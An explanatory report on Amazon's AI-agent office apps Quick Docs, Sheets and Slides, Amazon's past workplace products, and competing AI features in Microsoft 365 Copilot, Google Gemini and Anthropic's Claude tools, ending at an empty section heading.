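# Amazon's Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides: AI office apps to rival Word, Excel and PowerPoint

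## What Amazon announced in November 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, announced the office apps Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides on 30 November 2026, just before re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. People and AI agents can edit the same document, spreadsheet or presentation in these apps. AWS promised customers early-access previews of Quick Docs in December 2026 and of Quick Sheets and Quick Slides in January 2027.

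An office suite is a set of apps for documents, spreadsheets and presentations that one company sells together. The two dominant suites are Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Google Workspace, which includes Docs, Sheets and Slides. Amazon's names for its apps are nearly identical to Google's.

AWS, which rents out computing power, storage and databases over the internet, is more familiar to programmers than to most office workers. It already competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. CNBC put the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud unit, at 72% of AWS's, up from 58% two years earlier, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Amazon Unveils AI-powered Word Processing and Spreadsheet Apps to Challenge Microsoft* (2026). The new apps extend that competition to everyday office software.

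An AI agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers in text. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS Adds Tools To Quick Productivity Software To Rival Google, Microsoft* (2026) describes agents as able to "perform actions with little to no human intervention". Thakkar's *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (2026) gives a modest example from AWS, in which a sales lead asks an agent to update a paragraph on a slide with feedback that a customer emailed the week before.

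A chatbot could rewrite that paragraph if the employee first found the email and pasted it in. An agent has to search the mailbox for the right message itself, pick out the relevant remarks, and edit the paragraph in a file where colleagues may also be working. It could make a mistake at any step, such as using an old message that the customer has since corrected. In the new apps, an agent can make its change as a tracked edit, which a person can accept or reject.

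The apps are part of AWS Quick, Amazon's AI workspace for employees. Workers can ask Quick about their company's files, messages and data. It also connects to their work apps and carries out tasks for them (AWS, 2026). Amazon launched the product in October 2025 as Amazon Quick Suite and later shortened the name to Amazon Quick. Amazon used the name AWS Quick in the November announcement, and press reports still use both Amazon Quick and AWS Quick.

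When Quick launched, it worked with Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for team chat. But GeekWire's *Amazon takes on Microsoft and Google in the workplace* noted that Amazon, unlike its rivals, had no office suite of its own, so it had to persuade people to use Quick on top of other companies' software. The three apps are Amazon's response to that weakness.

### The announcement and the case for new apps

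Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI, presented the apps at a press briefing on 26 November and spoke of a "new kind of productivity suite" in which people and agents work together, as reported by Kelly (2026), in *AWS Quick*. The official announcement, by Jigar Thakkar, another AWS vice president, went online at 08:01 UTC on Monday 30 November. That was one minute past midnight in Las Vegas, which probably explains why Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Takes On Microsoft Office With AI-Native Docs, Sheets and Slides*, places the announcement on Sunday night.

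Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, returned to the subject in the re:Invent keynote. According to Millward (2026), in *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools*, he explained that customers increasingly want to stay inside Quick rather than move among several applications.

Quick Docs is a word processor in which an employee can assign a comment to a colleague or to Quick, which then drafts the change. Quick Sheets is a spreadsheet program with more than 500 functions and pivot tables, which group and total the rows of a larger table. Quick Slides is a presentation program that can also turn an existing document into editable slides. All three run online, and users will be able to import Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and export their work to Microsoft's formats.

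Thakkar justifies building new apps by arguing that most productivity tools date from decades before AI agents and that their makers added AI later. AWS calls its own design "agent-first", meaning that it designed the software from the start for agents as well as people. Sivasubramanian told CNBC that AWS began work on Quick Docs after observing people collaborate with agents and concluding that Word "simply was not the right tool".

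Faisal reports a more practical complaint. Quick could already draft documents, but customers kept exporting them to Word or Excel, sending the files to colleagues and importing the changes back. An agent working from the copy in Quick would not have the colleagues' changes until someone imported them.

This complaint seems a better guide to what is new than the phrase "agent-first", because Quick could already do a lot with office files before November. In April it gained the ability to create Word, PowerPoint and Excel files from a conversation, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document and visual creation in chat* (2026). In August AWS released extensions that let Quick work inside Microsoft's own programs. AWS's *Amazon Quick Microsoft 365 extensions are now generally available* (2026) lists tasks such as marking up documents in Word, building financial models and managing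 an Outlook inbox.

Agents could already write spreadsheets and edit Word documents. In November, AWS added its own editor, which keeps the shared file, its comments and the agent in one place. According to GeekRadar's *AWS Quick puts an agent inside the document* (2026), the practical test begins once a draft exists. For example, if a customer renegotiates a contract, salespeople and accountants need to trace the new terms through every unfinished file. AWS also updated the Microsoft 365 extensions in November, so teams that would rather stay with Microsoft can use Quick without moving their files.

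### What customers can open so far

Some of the coverage made the apps sound closer to release than they were. Chen (2026), in *Amazon's AI workspace launches docs, sheets and slides apps*, used "launches" for products due in December and January. Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches AWS Quick, an AI-powered workspace*, used it for the whole workspace, which was then more than a year old. CBS News' *Amazon introduces docs, sheets and slides tools* gives the exact dates, with Docs due in preview in December 2026 and Sheets and Slides in January 2027.

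The word "preview" also covers more than one kind of access. The key to AWS's *reCap Summary 2025* (2026), a digest of the previous year's conference announcements, has four labels for the status of a product:

- generally available, which means that customers can buy and use the finished product;
- public preview, which is open to customers who want to try an unfinished one;
- gated preview, where AWS decides who gets in;
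- coming soon.

Quick Docs appears to be in a gated preview. Kowalski (2026) reported on 2 December, in *AWS Quick Docs Preview Is Invite-Only*, that a company's administrator has to request access and supply an AWS account number. Employees therefore cannot turn on Docs themselves, even if their company already pays for Quick. The preview runs in five AWS Regions, the geographical areas where AWS groups its data centers.

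Two days later, Millward reported in the trade publication CRN that AWS had started its rollout of Quick Docs. This probably means that the first customers were entering the preview that Kowalski describes, which AWS had promised for December. Nothing in Millward's account points to a general release. Previews of Quick Sheets and Quick Slides were due in January.

AWS has not said when any of the three apps will be generally available. GeekRadar noted the omission on the day of the announcement, and CNBC reported only that Docs would become broadly available "later". A company planning to move its staff to the new apps knows the month in which it may be able to test each one, but not when it could rely on them. Sivasubramanian told CNBC that the apps will cost nothing extra for workers with Quick subscriptions, although on 2 December AWS's pricing page listed six plans and did not mention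 the apps.

Amazon says more than 150,000 of its employees use the technology behind Quick Docs each month, and Sivasubramanian said an internal version won "huge traction" within a few weeks. This makes it unlikely that Docs is only a mock-up for a conference. Internal use is weaker evidence of how well the product will suit other companies, because Amazon's employees work with Amazon's own systems and the count covers the underlying technology, which may differ from the version customers receive.

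Thakkar also names 3M, Allianz, BMW Group, EchoStar, GoDaddy, Hyundai, Mondelez and New York Life as users of Quick. They are customers of the existing workspace and may not have tried the new apps. The demonstration images show a slide, a sales forecast and a document with a comment from Quick, but all are filled with example records and provide little evidence. For now, most of what outsiders can learn about how the apps behave comes from AWS.

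### The other features

AWS announced several additions to Quick on the same day: a catalog of tools for particular industries, a plan to put Quick on HP computers, a voice mode, a connection to its coding tool Kiro, a way to hand work to other agents, and unprompted alerts.

Customers could try the industry catalog soonest, since its preview opened on 30 November. It covers automotive companies, financial services, law, life sciences, oil and gas, power and utilities, and telecommunications. For each field, it offers ready-made agents, connectors that let Quick read from or act in another system, and other add-ons. Employees are meant to be able to use these tools without knowing how to build them. Rahul Pathak, an AWS vice president, told Millward that the catalog was "a starting point" and that there was much for partner companies to fill in. AWS and HP plan to offer Quick on selected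 HP computers in 2027.

The alerts relate most closely to the new apps. Quick can monitor email, chats, documents and dashboards for news that affects a piece of work, and prepare a revised slide or proposal. In Thakkar's example, a company's leaders approve new discount rates in a meeting, and Quick suggests the matching change to the finance team's forecast spreadsheet. Customers will not be able to test this before January, at least in Quick Sheets.

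## Amazon's workplace software from WorkMail to Quick, 2015 to 2026

Amazon had been selling software to office workers for almost twelve years when it announced Quick Docs. Its early products for email, file storage and meetings did poorly, and AWS has closed two of them and will close the third in 2027. Meanwhile, Amazon became one of Microsoft's largest office software customers. Quick grew out of a separate product, a business chatbot that AWS announced in 2023.

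### WorkMail, WorkDocs and Chime

Amazon (2015) announced WorkMail, an email and calendar service for businesses, on 28 January 2015. It pitched the service to IT departments as a way to stop buying and maintaining their own mail servers and instead pay AWS a monthly fee for each mailbox. Companies could choose the region where AWS stored their mail and control the encryption keys, and employees could keep using Microsoft Outlook. WorkMail connected to WorkDocs, an AWS file storage and sharing service formerly called Zocalo.

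Amazon fully released WorkMail in January 2016, at $4 per user per month. Microsoft charged the same for its entry-level email service. But Constellation Research's *Amazon WorkMail Goes GA* (2016) pointed out that for $5, both Microsoft and Google sold entry-level versions of their whole office suites, including video calls. Alan Lepofsky, an analyst at the firm, asked why a world dominated by Gmail and Microsoft's Exchange needed another email system. He saw possible buyers in companies very concerned about where their data is stored and companies that already built their applications on AWS.

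Chime followed in February 2017. It offered voice and video calls, chat rooms and web conferences, and competed with Skype for Business, Cisco Spark and Google Hangouts. *Amazon Is Challenging Microsoft and Cisco With a Yet Another Service* (Darrow, 2017) quotes Gene Farrell, then an AWS vice president, as saying that customers found their existing conferencing tools "clunky, and expensive". Chime showed the host of a call which participant's line was noisy, so that the host could mute it. Darrow added that it was unclear how well WorkDocs and AWS's other office products were selling, although Amazon said they had gained good traction.

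Less than two weeks later, the technology news site The Information reported that AWS was preparing a rival to Microsoft Office and Google's suite. Darrow (2017) wrote in *Amazon Targets Microsoft's Office Megalith* that the project was at an early stage and that Amazon had no comment. Darrow found the report easy to believe because Microsoft and Google were using their strong application businesses to build clouds that competed with AWS, which gave AWS good reason to go after those applications. Darrow expected a word processor, a spreadsheet program and presentation software, the same three kinds of app that AWS announced in November 2026. But Amazon still had no office suite in October 2025, and it is unclear what became of the 2017 project.

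In 2018 AWS added other companies' editors to WorkDocs. From 6 June, users with Office 365 licenses could open WorkDocs files in the online versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint (AWS, 2018). On 21 June AWS added an editor from the software company Hancom, which WorkDocs users could use at no extra cost and without a Microsoft license (AWS, 2018). Barr's *New Collaborative Editing for Amazon WorkDocs* gives an example in which an employee creates a document in the browser, shares it with a colleague and watches the colleague's changes appear. WorkDocs saved a new version once everyone had left the editing session.

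This was probably the closest Amazon came to Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides before 2026. People could write documents, fill in spreadsheets and build presentations together inside an Amazon product. But both editors belonged to other companies, so AWS presumably had little freedom to redesign them.

### The closures and the reasons given

AWS has closed WorkDocs and Chime and has set a date to close WorkMail. The dates below come from AWS notices and lists, including *Services in Full Shutdown*, *Update on Support for Amazon Chime* and *Amazon WorkMail end of support*. The date WorkDocs stopped taking new customers comes from a notice at the top of an older AWS post that recommended the product, *Five reasons to enable Amazon WorkDocs within your Amazon WorkSpaces environment*.

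| Product | Purpose | Closed to new customers | End of support | Alternatives AWS named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkDocs | File storage and sharing | 25 April 2024 | 25 April 2025 | Moving files to Amazon S3, AWS's general storage service |
| Chime | Meetings, calls and chat | 19 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | AWS Wickr, Zoom, Webex, Slack |
| WorkMail | Email and calendars | 30 April 2026 | 31 March 2027 | Kopano Cloud, Zoho Mail, Zoom Mail |

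Some Chime customers received extensions, which ran out on 8 September 2026. According to AWS, free accounts kept the chat features after that date but could no longer schedule or host meetings.

AWS explained little in these notices. It said it decided to end Chime and WorkMail "after careful consideration". Tech Reformers' *Amazon WorkDocs Woes* quotes "difficult decision" from the WorkDocs message, which its author found when logging in to prepare a customer training session.

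An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire (2025) that Chime's "use outside of Amazon was limited" and that Amazon's partners had good products. GeekWire judged Chime basically adequate but said it lacked many of its rivals' advanced features. People outside Amazon were mostly unfamiliar with the program, so they took longer to join meetings and adjust their settings, and Amazon employees got into the habit of apologizing for it. Office documents have a similar problem, because people often send them to other companies, where the recipients have to be able to open them.

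Thurrott's *Amazon Kills Chime, Adopts Zoom and Microsoft 365* compares Amazon with the companies that took on Microsoft Office in the 1990s and lost. The Next Web's *Amazon tried selling office software and failed* attributes Amazon's failure to competing on Microsoft's terms, with general-purpose tools for office workers. A Bloomberg article, reprinted as The Financial Gazette's *Amazon launches AI productivity software for office workers*, describes AWS as reluctant to commit to a broad set of business applications. Many companies that sell such applications are also AWS customers, and even occasional one-off products alarmed them.

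None of these accounts includes sales figures, so it is hard to say how much each cause mattered. Constellation Research's 2016 price comparison seems the most convincing evidence, partly because the firm made it before anyone knew how WorkMail would do. A company that bought WorkMail still needed a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Microsoft and Google sold both together with email for about a dollar more than WorkMail alone cost.

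The closures are recent enough for customers to remember. AWS shut WorkDocs 19 months before it announced Quick Docs. On 31 March 2026, eight months before it announced the new apps, AWS said it would end WorkMail, according to its *Services in Sunset*. Customers of all three products had about a year to move, which AWS describes as typical.

### Amazon Connect

AWS's one clear success in business applications has been Amazon Connect, a contact-center service that support workers use to handle customers' questions. In 2025 its revenue reached a pace of $1 billion a year. This is still small for AWS, whose total revenue that year was $128.7 billion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*.

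In April 2026 AWS renamed the service Amazon Customer Connect and used the Connect name for a family of products. Connect Decisions helps supply chain planners forecast demand, using more than 25 tools Amazon built for its own logistics. Connect Talent interviews job applicants by voice and scores them, mainly for employers that hire in large numbers. Connect Health, which AWS had released in March, handles tasks such as scheduling appointments and drafting clinical notes. According to The Next Web, these products follow a pattern in which Amazon solves a problem in its own operations, then sells the solution to other companies through AWS.

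On that reading, Amazon does well with specialized tools in fields where it has unusual experience, and badly with general office software. The Next Web made this argument seven months before AWS announced Quick Docs, but it also counts against the new apps. Word processors are among the most general kinds of office software, and Amazon has no obvious advantage in writing documents like the one it has in running warehouses.

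### Amazon as a Microsoft 365 customer

Amazon's employees long used versions of Microsoft Office that ran on Amazon's servers. In October 2023, Insider reported that Amazon had agreed to pay Microsoft $1 billion over five years for more than 1 million user subscriptions to the cloud-based Microsoft 365. Insider relied on an unnamed person and an internal memo, and neither company had confirmed the deal when Rama (2023) wrote about it in *Strange Bedfellows*.

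If the reported figures are right, Amazon agreed to pay at most about $200 per seat per year, or $17 a month. Techzine's *Amazon delays introduction of Microsoft 365 after hacks*, which follows a Bloomberg report, puts expected users at about 1.5 million, which would lower the price to about $11 a month. The price still depends on Insider's reporting. The Microsoft 365 rollout is better established, because CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, discussed it on the record in December 2024.

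Amazon had planned to move its staff between November 2023 and the end of 2024. But in January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a hacker group linked to Russia, had broken into the email accounts of some of its employees, including senior executives and security staff. Moses advised Amazon's leaders to suspend the rollout. Moses said Microsoft could not then tell Amazon whether the hackers were out of Microsoft's systems.

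Amazon then examined Microsoft 365 itself and sent Microsoft a list of changes it wanted. It asked for better checks that users had permission to open the apps. It also wanted a detailed record of what they did there, available almost immediately, so that its automated systems could look for suspicious activity. Microsoft had assembled the suite from once-separate products that verified and tracked users in different ways, some of which fell short of Amazon's standards. Engineers from both companies worked on the changes for months. Moses said Microsoft would offer the improvements to its other customers.

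According to Moses, Amazon paused the rollout in early 2024. Thurrott places the pause in late 2024, but that is when Bloomberg reported it.

By February 2025 Amazon had resumed the rollout, giving employees Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and Loop. That month it told staff that Zoom would replace Chime for internal meetings, although its Microsoft subscription already covered Teams. Staff could use Teams where they needed close integration with Microsoft 365. GeekWire thought choosing Zoom made sense because Zoom is an AWS customer and Microsoft is AWS's rival. Thurrott thought Amazon could not avoid Microsoft 365 but wanted to use it as little as possible.

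Amazon's experience shows how hard it is for a large company to do without Microsoft's office suite. Amazon signed the contract even though it had its own email, file storage and meeting products, plenty of engineers and a strong commercial reason to avoid paying Microsoft.

### From Amazon Q to the Microsoft 365 extensions

AWS announced Amazon Q, a chatbot for businesses, on 28 November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft was already selling its Copilot assistant for use inside Office. Fortune's *Amazon launches its answer to ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Q could summarize material, help with everyday messages and draft texts such as blog posts. Companies could also connect it to their own data and systems. WorkDocs had let employees store and share files, whereas Q let them ask questions about company information and get written answers.

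Business Insider reported, citing internal review documents, that Q had suffered from accuracy problems, according to Tech Brew's *Amazon claims its new workplace AI software can curb app sprawl*.

Quick Suite, launched in October 2025, built on Q and could do more tasks for employees, such as sending a message, updating a support ticket or guiding a new colleague through setup. Quick Research wrote reports with citations, Quick Flows handled simple repetitive tasks, Quick Automate ran longer processes across a company, and Quick Sight analyzed data and drew charts. Hundreds of companies had tested the suite before its release. AWS marketing chief Julia White told Bloomberg that AWS was encouraging customers of Q's business version to switch, according to GeekWire.

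Jose Kunnackal John, the director of Quick Suite, told Tech Brew that every workplace tool now had its own AI and that employees' information was spread among those tools. Quick was supposed to bring that information together. This was a sensible aim for a company without an office suite, since Amazon could present itself as a neutral party that worked with everyone's software. It also meant that documents stayed in Microsoft's or Google's apps.

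On 28 April 2026, AWS introduced a desktop app for Quick and added the ability to create finished files in chat. Until then, employers had chosen Quick for their staff. Now individuals could sign up for a free version without being AWS customers or providing a credit card. According to AWS, a user could ask for a briefing based on meeting notes, refine it in conversation or edit it directly, and download it as a Word, PowerPoint, Excel or PDF file. Quick could also create charts and infographics for these files, a feature still in preview.

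Two days later AWS approached the same files from the other side. With a Microsoft 365 extension, a user could bring Quick to a document that already existed. AWS previewed new extensions for Excel and PowerPoint and improved an earlier one for Word, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint extensions and updates the Word extension* (2026). The differences from creating files in chat were practical:

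- In Word, Quick could make changes throughout a document with change tracking switched on, and reply to comments as a reviewer.
- In Excel, it could import and clean data, then build pivot tables and charts in the user's own workbook.
- In PowerPoint, it could build and refine slides from data in Quick, using the company's templates.

The extensions became generally available on 17 August 2026. By then AWS had added an Outlook extension that let Quick sort a user's inbox by priority, schedule meetings and draft replies that took the rest of the inbox into account.

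The Word extension works in a panel beside the document. In its listing on Microsoft's marketplace, AWS states that Quick does not read the document while the panel is closed and receives no content until the user sends a request. This protects privacy, but it also means that Quick will not look at colleagues' changes to a contract until someone opens the panel and asks. Quick stores each conversation for 30 days, and AWS advises users to check its answers for accuracy.

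### The case for having no franchise to protect

In 2026, AWS began to present its weak position in office software as an advantage. White, a former longtime Microsoft executive, said in April that AWS did not have "a franchise to protect" or a large software-as-a-service business, which rents software to customers online, usually for a monthly fee per user. He argued that this made it easier for AWS than for other companies to design products around agents.

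In the published remarks, White did not explain why it would be harder, but there are two plausible reasons. A company that charges for each user may lose money if agents let its customers manage with fewer employees. Fundamentally redesigning its programs is also risky, because hundreds of millions of people rely on them working as they always have. Amazon has hardly any such users, so it has neither problem.

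Garman, the AWS chief executive, also told Oreskovic that he did not think personal productivity software had "really been remade for the last 30 years", and that he expected agents to change nearly every kind of application. But he said other companies would build the vast majority of successful applications, and AWS hoped to build a handful.

The Next Web wrote that if agents replace applications, it matters little that Microsoft 365 has 450 million business users, and AWS can reach customers through the cloud services it already sells them. But it warned that companies may prefer to add AI to the software they already own, as they usually have with new technology, and that AWS's new products could then fail as WorkMail did.

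The disagreement is about whether agents will replace applications or work inside them. Amazon's releases since April fit the second possibility better. It first released extensions that put Quick inside Word and Excel, for customers who wanted to keep those programs. Then it built its own three office apps, with comments, formulas and slides familiar to Office users. AWS evidently expects people to keep working in documents for some time, even if agents do more of the writing.

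A weaker version of White's argument could still hold despite this. Amazon may find it easier to design a new editor around agents than Microsoft would to rebuild Word, which is close to Thakkar's case for the new apps. But a company that switches to a better-designed editor still has to move its files and retrain its staff. AWS's lack of an established office software business doesn't reduce that work, and it means Amazon starts with few users.

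### Drafts that left Quick

Faisal reported a complaint that customers had to re-import drafts they had exported from Quick. They had to do this because, as AWS had built Quick by the summer of 2026, a downloaded Word or Excel file was a separate copy.

Suppose a finance manager asks Quick for a department's budget, downloads it as an Excel file and emails it to two colleagues. One corrects the travel costs and the other adds a new hire. Someone then has to combine the two versions and import the result into Quick before asking for a revised forecast. Otherwise, Quick will use the old travel costs and omit the new hire's salary. If the colleagues explained their changes in an email or a comment, that explanation can easily be left out of the import.

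The extensions partly solved the problem by letting users open the latest version of a file in Excel and ask Quick to work on it there, without importing it. But anyone who wanted Quick's help in the file needed a suitable Quick subscription as well as Microsoft's software, and had to ask for help each time. AWS responded in November with its own editor.

AWS gives this explanation for the new apps without figures on how often customers made the round trip or how long it took. The explanation is believable, since emailing a spreadsheet around an office creates the same difficulty. However, customers presumably exported their drafts because their colleagues worked in Word and Excel, so Quick Docs and Quick Sheets will remove that step only for teams whose members all agree to open the file in Quick.

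## AI in rival office software, 2023 to 2026

Customers could export drafts from Quick to Word or Excel, which had their own AI. Microsoft has spent three years adding an assistant to its office apps, and Google has done much the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a popular assistant and added a spreadsheet and a whiteboard to it in November 2026, three weeks before Amazon's announcement.

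### Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Microsoft released Microsoft 365 Copilot to large companies in November 2023. It cost $30 per user per month on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription. In Word, Copilot could draft text from a short request, rewrite a passage or summarize a long document.

Copilot was much weaker at changing a finished file. According to Microsoft's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), the AI models of the time were not powerful enough to operate the apps. Copilot could answer questions about a document but often failed when a user asked it to make changes to it. An assistant with this limitation can explain how to build a pivot table, but the analyst has to build it.

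In September 2025, Microsoft began giving all users of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote a chatbot in a pane beside their work (Patton, 2025, *Copilot Chat comes to the Microsoft 365 apps*). This brought Copilot to many people whose employers had not bought the $30 version.

On 22 April 2026, six days before AWS introduced its desktop app for Quick, Microsoft made what it calls agentic capabilities generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and turned them on by default for customers who pay for Copilot. Copilot can now carry out a series of edits in the open file using the app's own features. In Excel it can write formulas, build tables and add charts. In Word it can restructure a document, and in PowerPoint it can update an old presentation with new figures while keeping to the company's template. People with Microsoft's Personal and Family plans can use these capabilities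 too.

Microsoft published some early results, which cover about a month:

| Measure | Excel | Word | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per user per week | up 67% | up 52% | up 11% |
| New users who kept using it | up 50% | up 11% | up 36% |
| Share of ratings that were a thumbs-up | up 65% | up 21% | up 25% |

These are relative changes, and Microsoft gave no starting levels. A 65% rise in the thumbs-up rate could mean a climb from 20% to 33% or from 50% to about 83%. More attempts could also mean that people had to repeat requests, although the higher satisfaction makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Excel gained the most on every measure, perhaps because a chatbot that cannot edit cells is of little use in a spreadsheet.

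The figures suggest that users preferred the new Copilot to the old one, but they don't measure how often its edits were correct. Microsoft said its next goal was more reliable editing, especially for "complex, high-stakes work like finance spreadsheets and legal documents".

### Cowork and Office in Copilot

Copilot in Word works on the document the user has open. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft announced in March 2026, handles longer tasks that draw on an employee's other work data. A consultant might ask it for a client briefing based on recent emails, meeting notes and a workbook of sales figures. Chief executive Satya Nadella told investors on an earnings call that Cowork became generally available in June and that Microsoft added usage-based charges in July (Microsoft, 2026).

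Microsoft then began to combine these tools. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new OS for work’* that a new Copilot app would bring together chat, Cowork, a coding tool, the Office apps and Autopilot, an agent that stays on and works in the background. In October, Nadella described the result to investors as one product that "comes with all of Office built in" (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

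Microsoft launched Office in Copilot at Ignite, its annual conference for IT professionals, less than two weeks before Amazon announced Quick Docs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* that people can open the three programs inside the Copilot app. This is close to Garman's reason for Amazon's apps, which was that customers want to stay inside Quick.

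Microsoft, like Amazon, announced features before releasing them. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at the conference and found only 76 generally available, most of them for Azure. The main features that Microsoft 365 customers could use immediately were Office in Copilot and a new home screen. Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) also presented Autopilot, the coding tool and the new Copilot Workspaces, but these required membership of an early-access program, an extra license or both.

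At the end of November, Microsoft customers could already have an agent edit a Word file inside an assistant, but Amazon customers had to wait for a preview to do the equivalent in Quick Docs.

### What Copilot costs

In March 2026, Microsoft also announced Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for large companies at $99 per user per month. It went on sale about two months later. E7 combines Copilot with three other products:

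- E5, previously Microsoft's top business subscription, which includes the Office apps;
- the Entra suite, which controls who can sign in to a company's systems and what they can open;
- Agent 365, which companies use to keep track of their AI agents and limit what the agents can do.

At the list price, a company with 10,000 employees would pay about $11.9 million a year for E7. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so many probably pay less.

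Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) warned in September that customers' bills could rise because Microsoft was adding pay-per-use charges to its flat monthly subscription. Nadella explains that the subscription gives every employee AI for everyday work, usually out of the IT department's budget, while individual departments will pay for agents that do more valuable work.

Smaller companies will face these charges by default. Microsoft planned to switch on usage-based billing on 2 November for Copilot Business, its version for organizations with up to 300 seats (Millward, 2026, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*). It later moved the date to 1 December and let the resellers who manage many of these accounts set the spending limit to zero. The default limit is 4,000 Copilot Credits per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

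Usage-based billing makes it harder to compare Copilot with its rivals, because a company can look up the price of a seat but can't easily predict how much its employees will ask agents to do. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office workers to adopt this kind of pricing more slowly than programmers have.

### How many people have Copilot

Microsoft first reported its number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026. It had 15 million among 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers, or about 3%. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, pointed out that the count left out consumer subscriptions and people using the Copilot Chat included with their subscriptions.

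Microsoft's Copilot reached 20 million paid seats in April, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and passed 30 million by the end of July, twice as many as six months earlier. About 7% of Microsoft's 450 million business users then had a paid seat.

Millward noted that Microsoft gave no new Copilot total in October. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that paid Microsoft 365 seats had grown to 470 million. July's Copilot figure is a little over 6% of that total, but this probably understates Copilot's share, because daily users grew by nearly 50% over the quarter and Copilot's revenue growth sped up.

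Large orders account for part of the increase. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, and HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats. The accounting firm EY has given E7 to 400,000 employees. In October, Volkswagen announced plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 people.

A paid seat shows only that an employer has bought access. Microsoft's evidence of use is less precise. It told investors in July that weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, and that customers were reaching "high usage" within days of installing it, compared with months a year earlier. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a given month, which would presumably include an employee who tried Copilot only once.

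The October results also showed annual growth in commercial seats slowing to 5%, from 6% in July, a small warning for Microsoft. Hood said weaker sales of some subscriptions had contributed. But the base was already very large, and the results gave no sign that customers were leaving for another office suite.

### Gemini in Docs, Sheets and Slides

Google began selling Duet AI, an assistant for Google Workspace, in August 2023 for $30 per user per month, almost the same time and price as Microsoft's assistant. Google renamed its assistant Gemini the following year.

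Gemini drafts and rewrites text in Docs, creates tables and formulas in Sheets, and makes images and new slides in Slides. A side panel that Google added in 2024 can summarize the open file and answer questions using the employee's email and other stored files. A salesperson writing a proposal in Docs can ask about a price that appears only in an old email.

Google differs from Microsoft mainly in how it charges. In January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as a separate add-on for businesses, included it in its Business and Enterprise plans, and raised the price of those plans. The Business Standard plan, for example, went from $12 to $14 per user per month for customers paying annually.

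A company that pays for Workspace gets Gemini whether or not its employees want it, so it doesn't have to decide whether AI is worth another $30 for each employee. This also means Google has no figure equivalent to Microsoft's 30 million Copilot seats, which makes the market harder to study. Amazon has chosen a similar approach for its new apps, which will come with a Quick subscription.

### OpenAI

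It is less clear whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an equivalent. Since October 2024, ChatGPT has had an editing space called canvas, where a user and the chatbot can revise text or code side by side. Canvas is useful for one person's draft, but it is far from a full office suite. In June 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had designed document collaboration tools that would compete with Microsoft and Google.

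In December 2026, Millward compared Amazon's new apps with products from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, but not OpenAI. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had not released a well-known office suite by then. OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to hesitate to release one, since Microsoft is a large investor in the company and a major user of its models.

### Claude Sheets, Whiteboards and Data

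Anthropic introduced three products on 10 November 2026. Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards are in beta. Claude Data is generally available and expands a dashboard tool that Anthropic released in beta in October. All three come with every paid Claude plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026).

Claude Sheets can produce a spreadsheet with several tabs, formulas and drop-down menus from a request such as "make a hiring budget". A team can share the sheet and edit it together with Claude, which outlines each cell it changes so people can check the edits. Anthropic says the functions are simple for now. For people who need all of Excel's features, it recommends exporting the file or using Claude's add-in for Excel.

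Claude Whiteboards is a shared board for planning. A team can describe a messy project aloud, and Claude lays it out as a timeline with dates and a person responsible for each task. After a meeting about what went wrong on a project, Claude can group everyone's notes by theme and draft a list of next steps. Users can also draw a box around part of the board and ask a question about it.

Whiteboards has more in common with the online whiteboard services Miro and Lucid than with Word, to which Millward likened it. Users can export their boards to both services. Claude can also turn a finished board into a document or presentation, but the November announcement did not include a new word processor or presentation program to match Quick Docs and Quick Slides.

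With Claude Data, employees can ask questions about figures in their company's databases and turn the answers into charts, dashboards or short narrated videos. A company's data specialists can certify the correct way to calculate a figure, such as monthly revenue, and charts that use that method carry a badge. This addresses the common problem of two departments bringing different totals to the same meeting. Certification and live sharing are still in beta.

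Anthropic also lets people open other companies' software within Claude. According to Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, a tool such as Confluence, which companies use for internal documentation, can fill the screen or appear beside the chat, and Claude can work in it with the user. Vonk thought Anthropic's earlier tools for sharing work had offered little to people who don't write code, and saw the new ones as an attempt to reach them. *Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets and Whiteboards, Previews Meetings* (Levytam, 2026) reports that a meetings product is coming soon.

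### Anthropic as partner, supplier and rival

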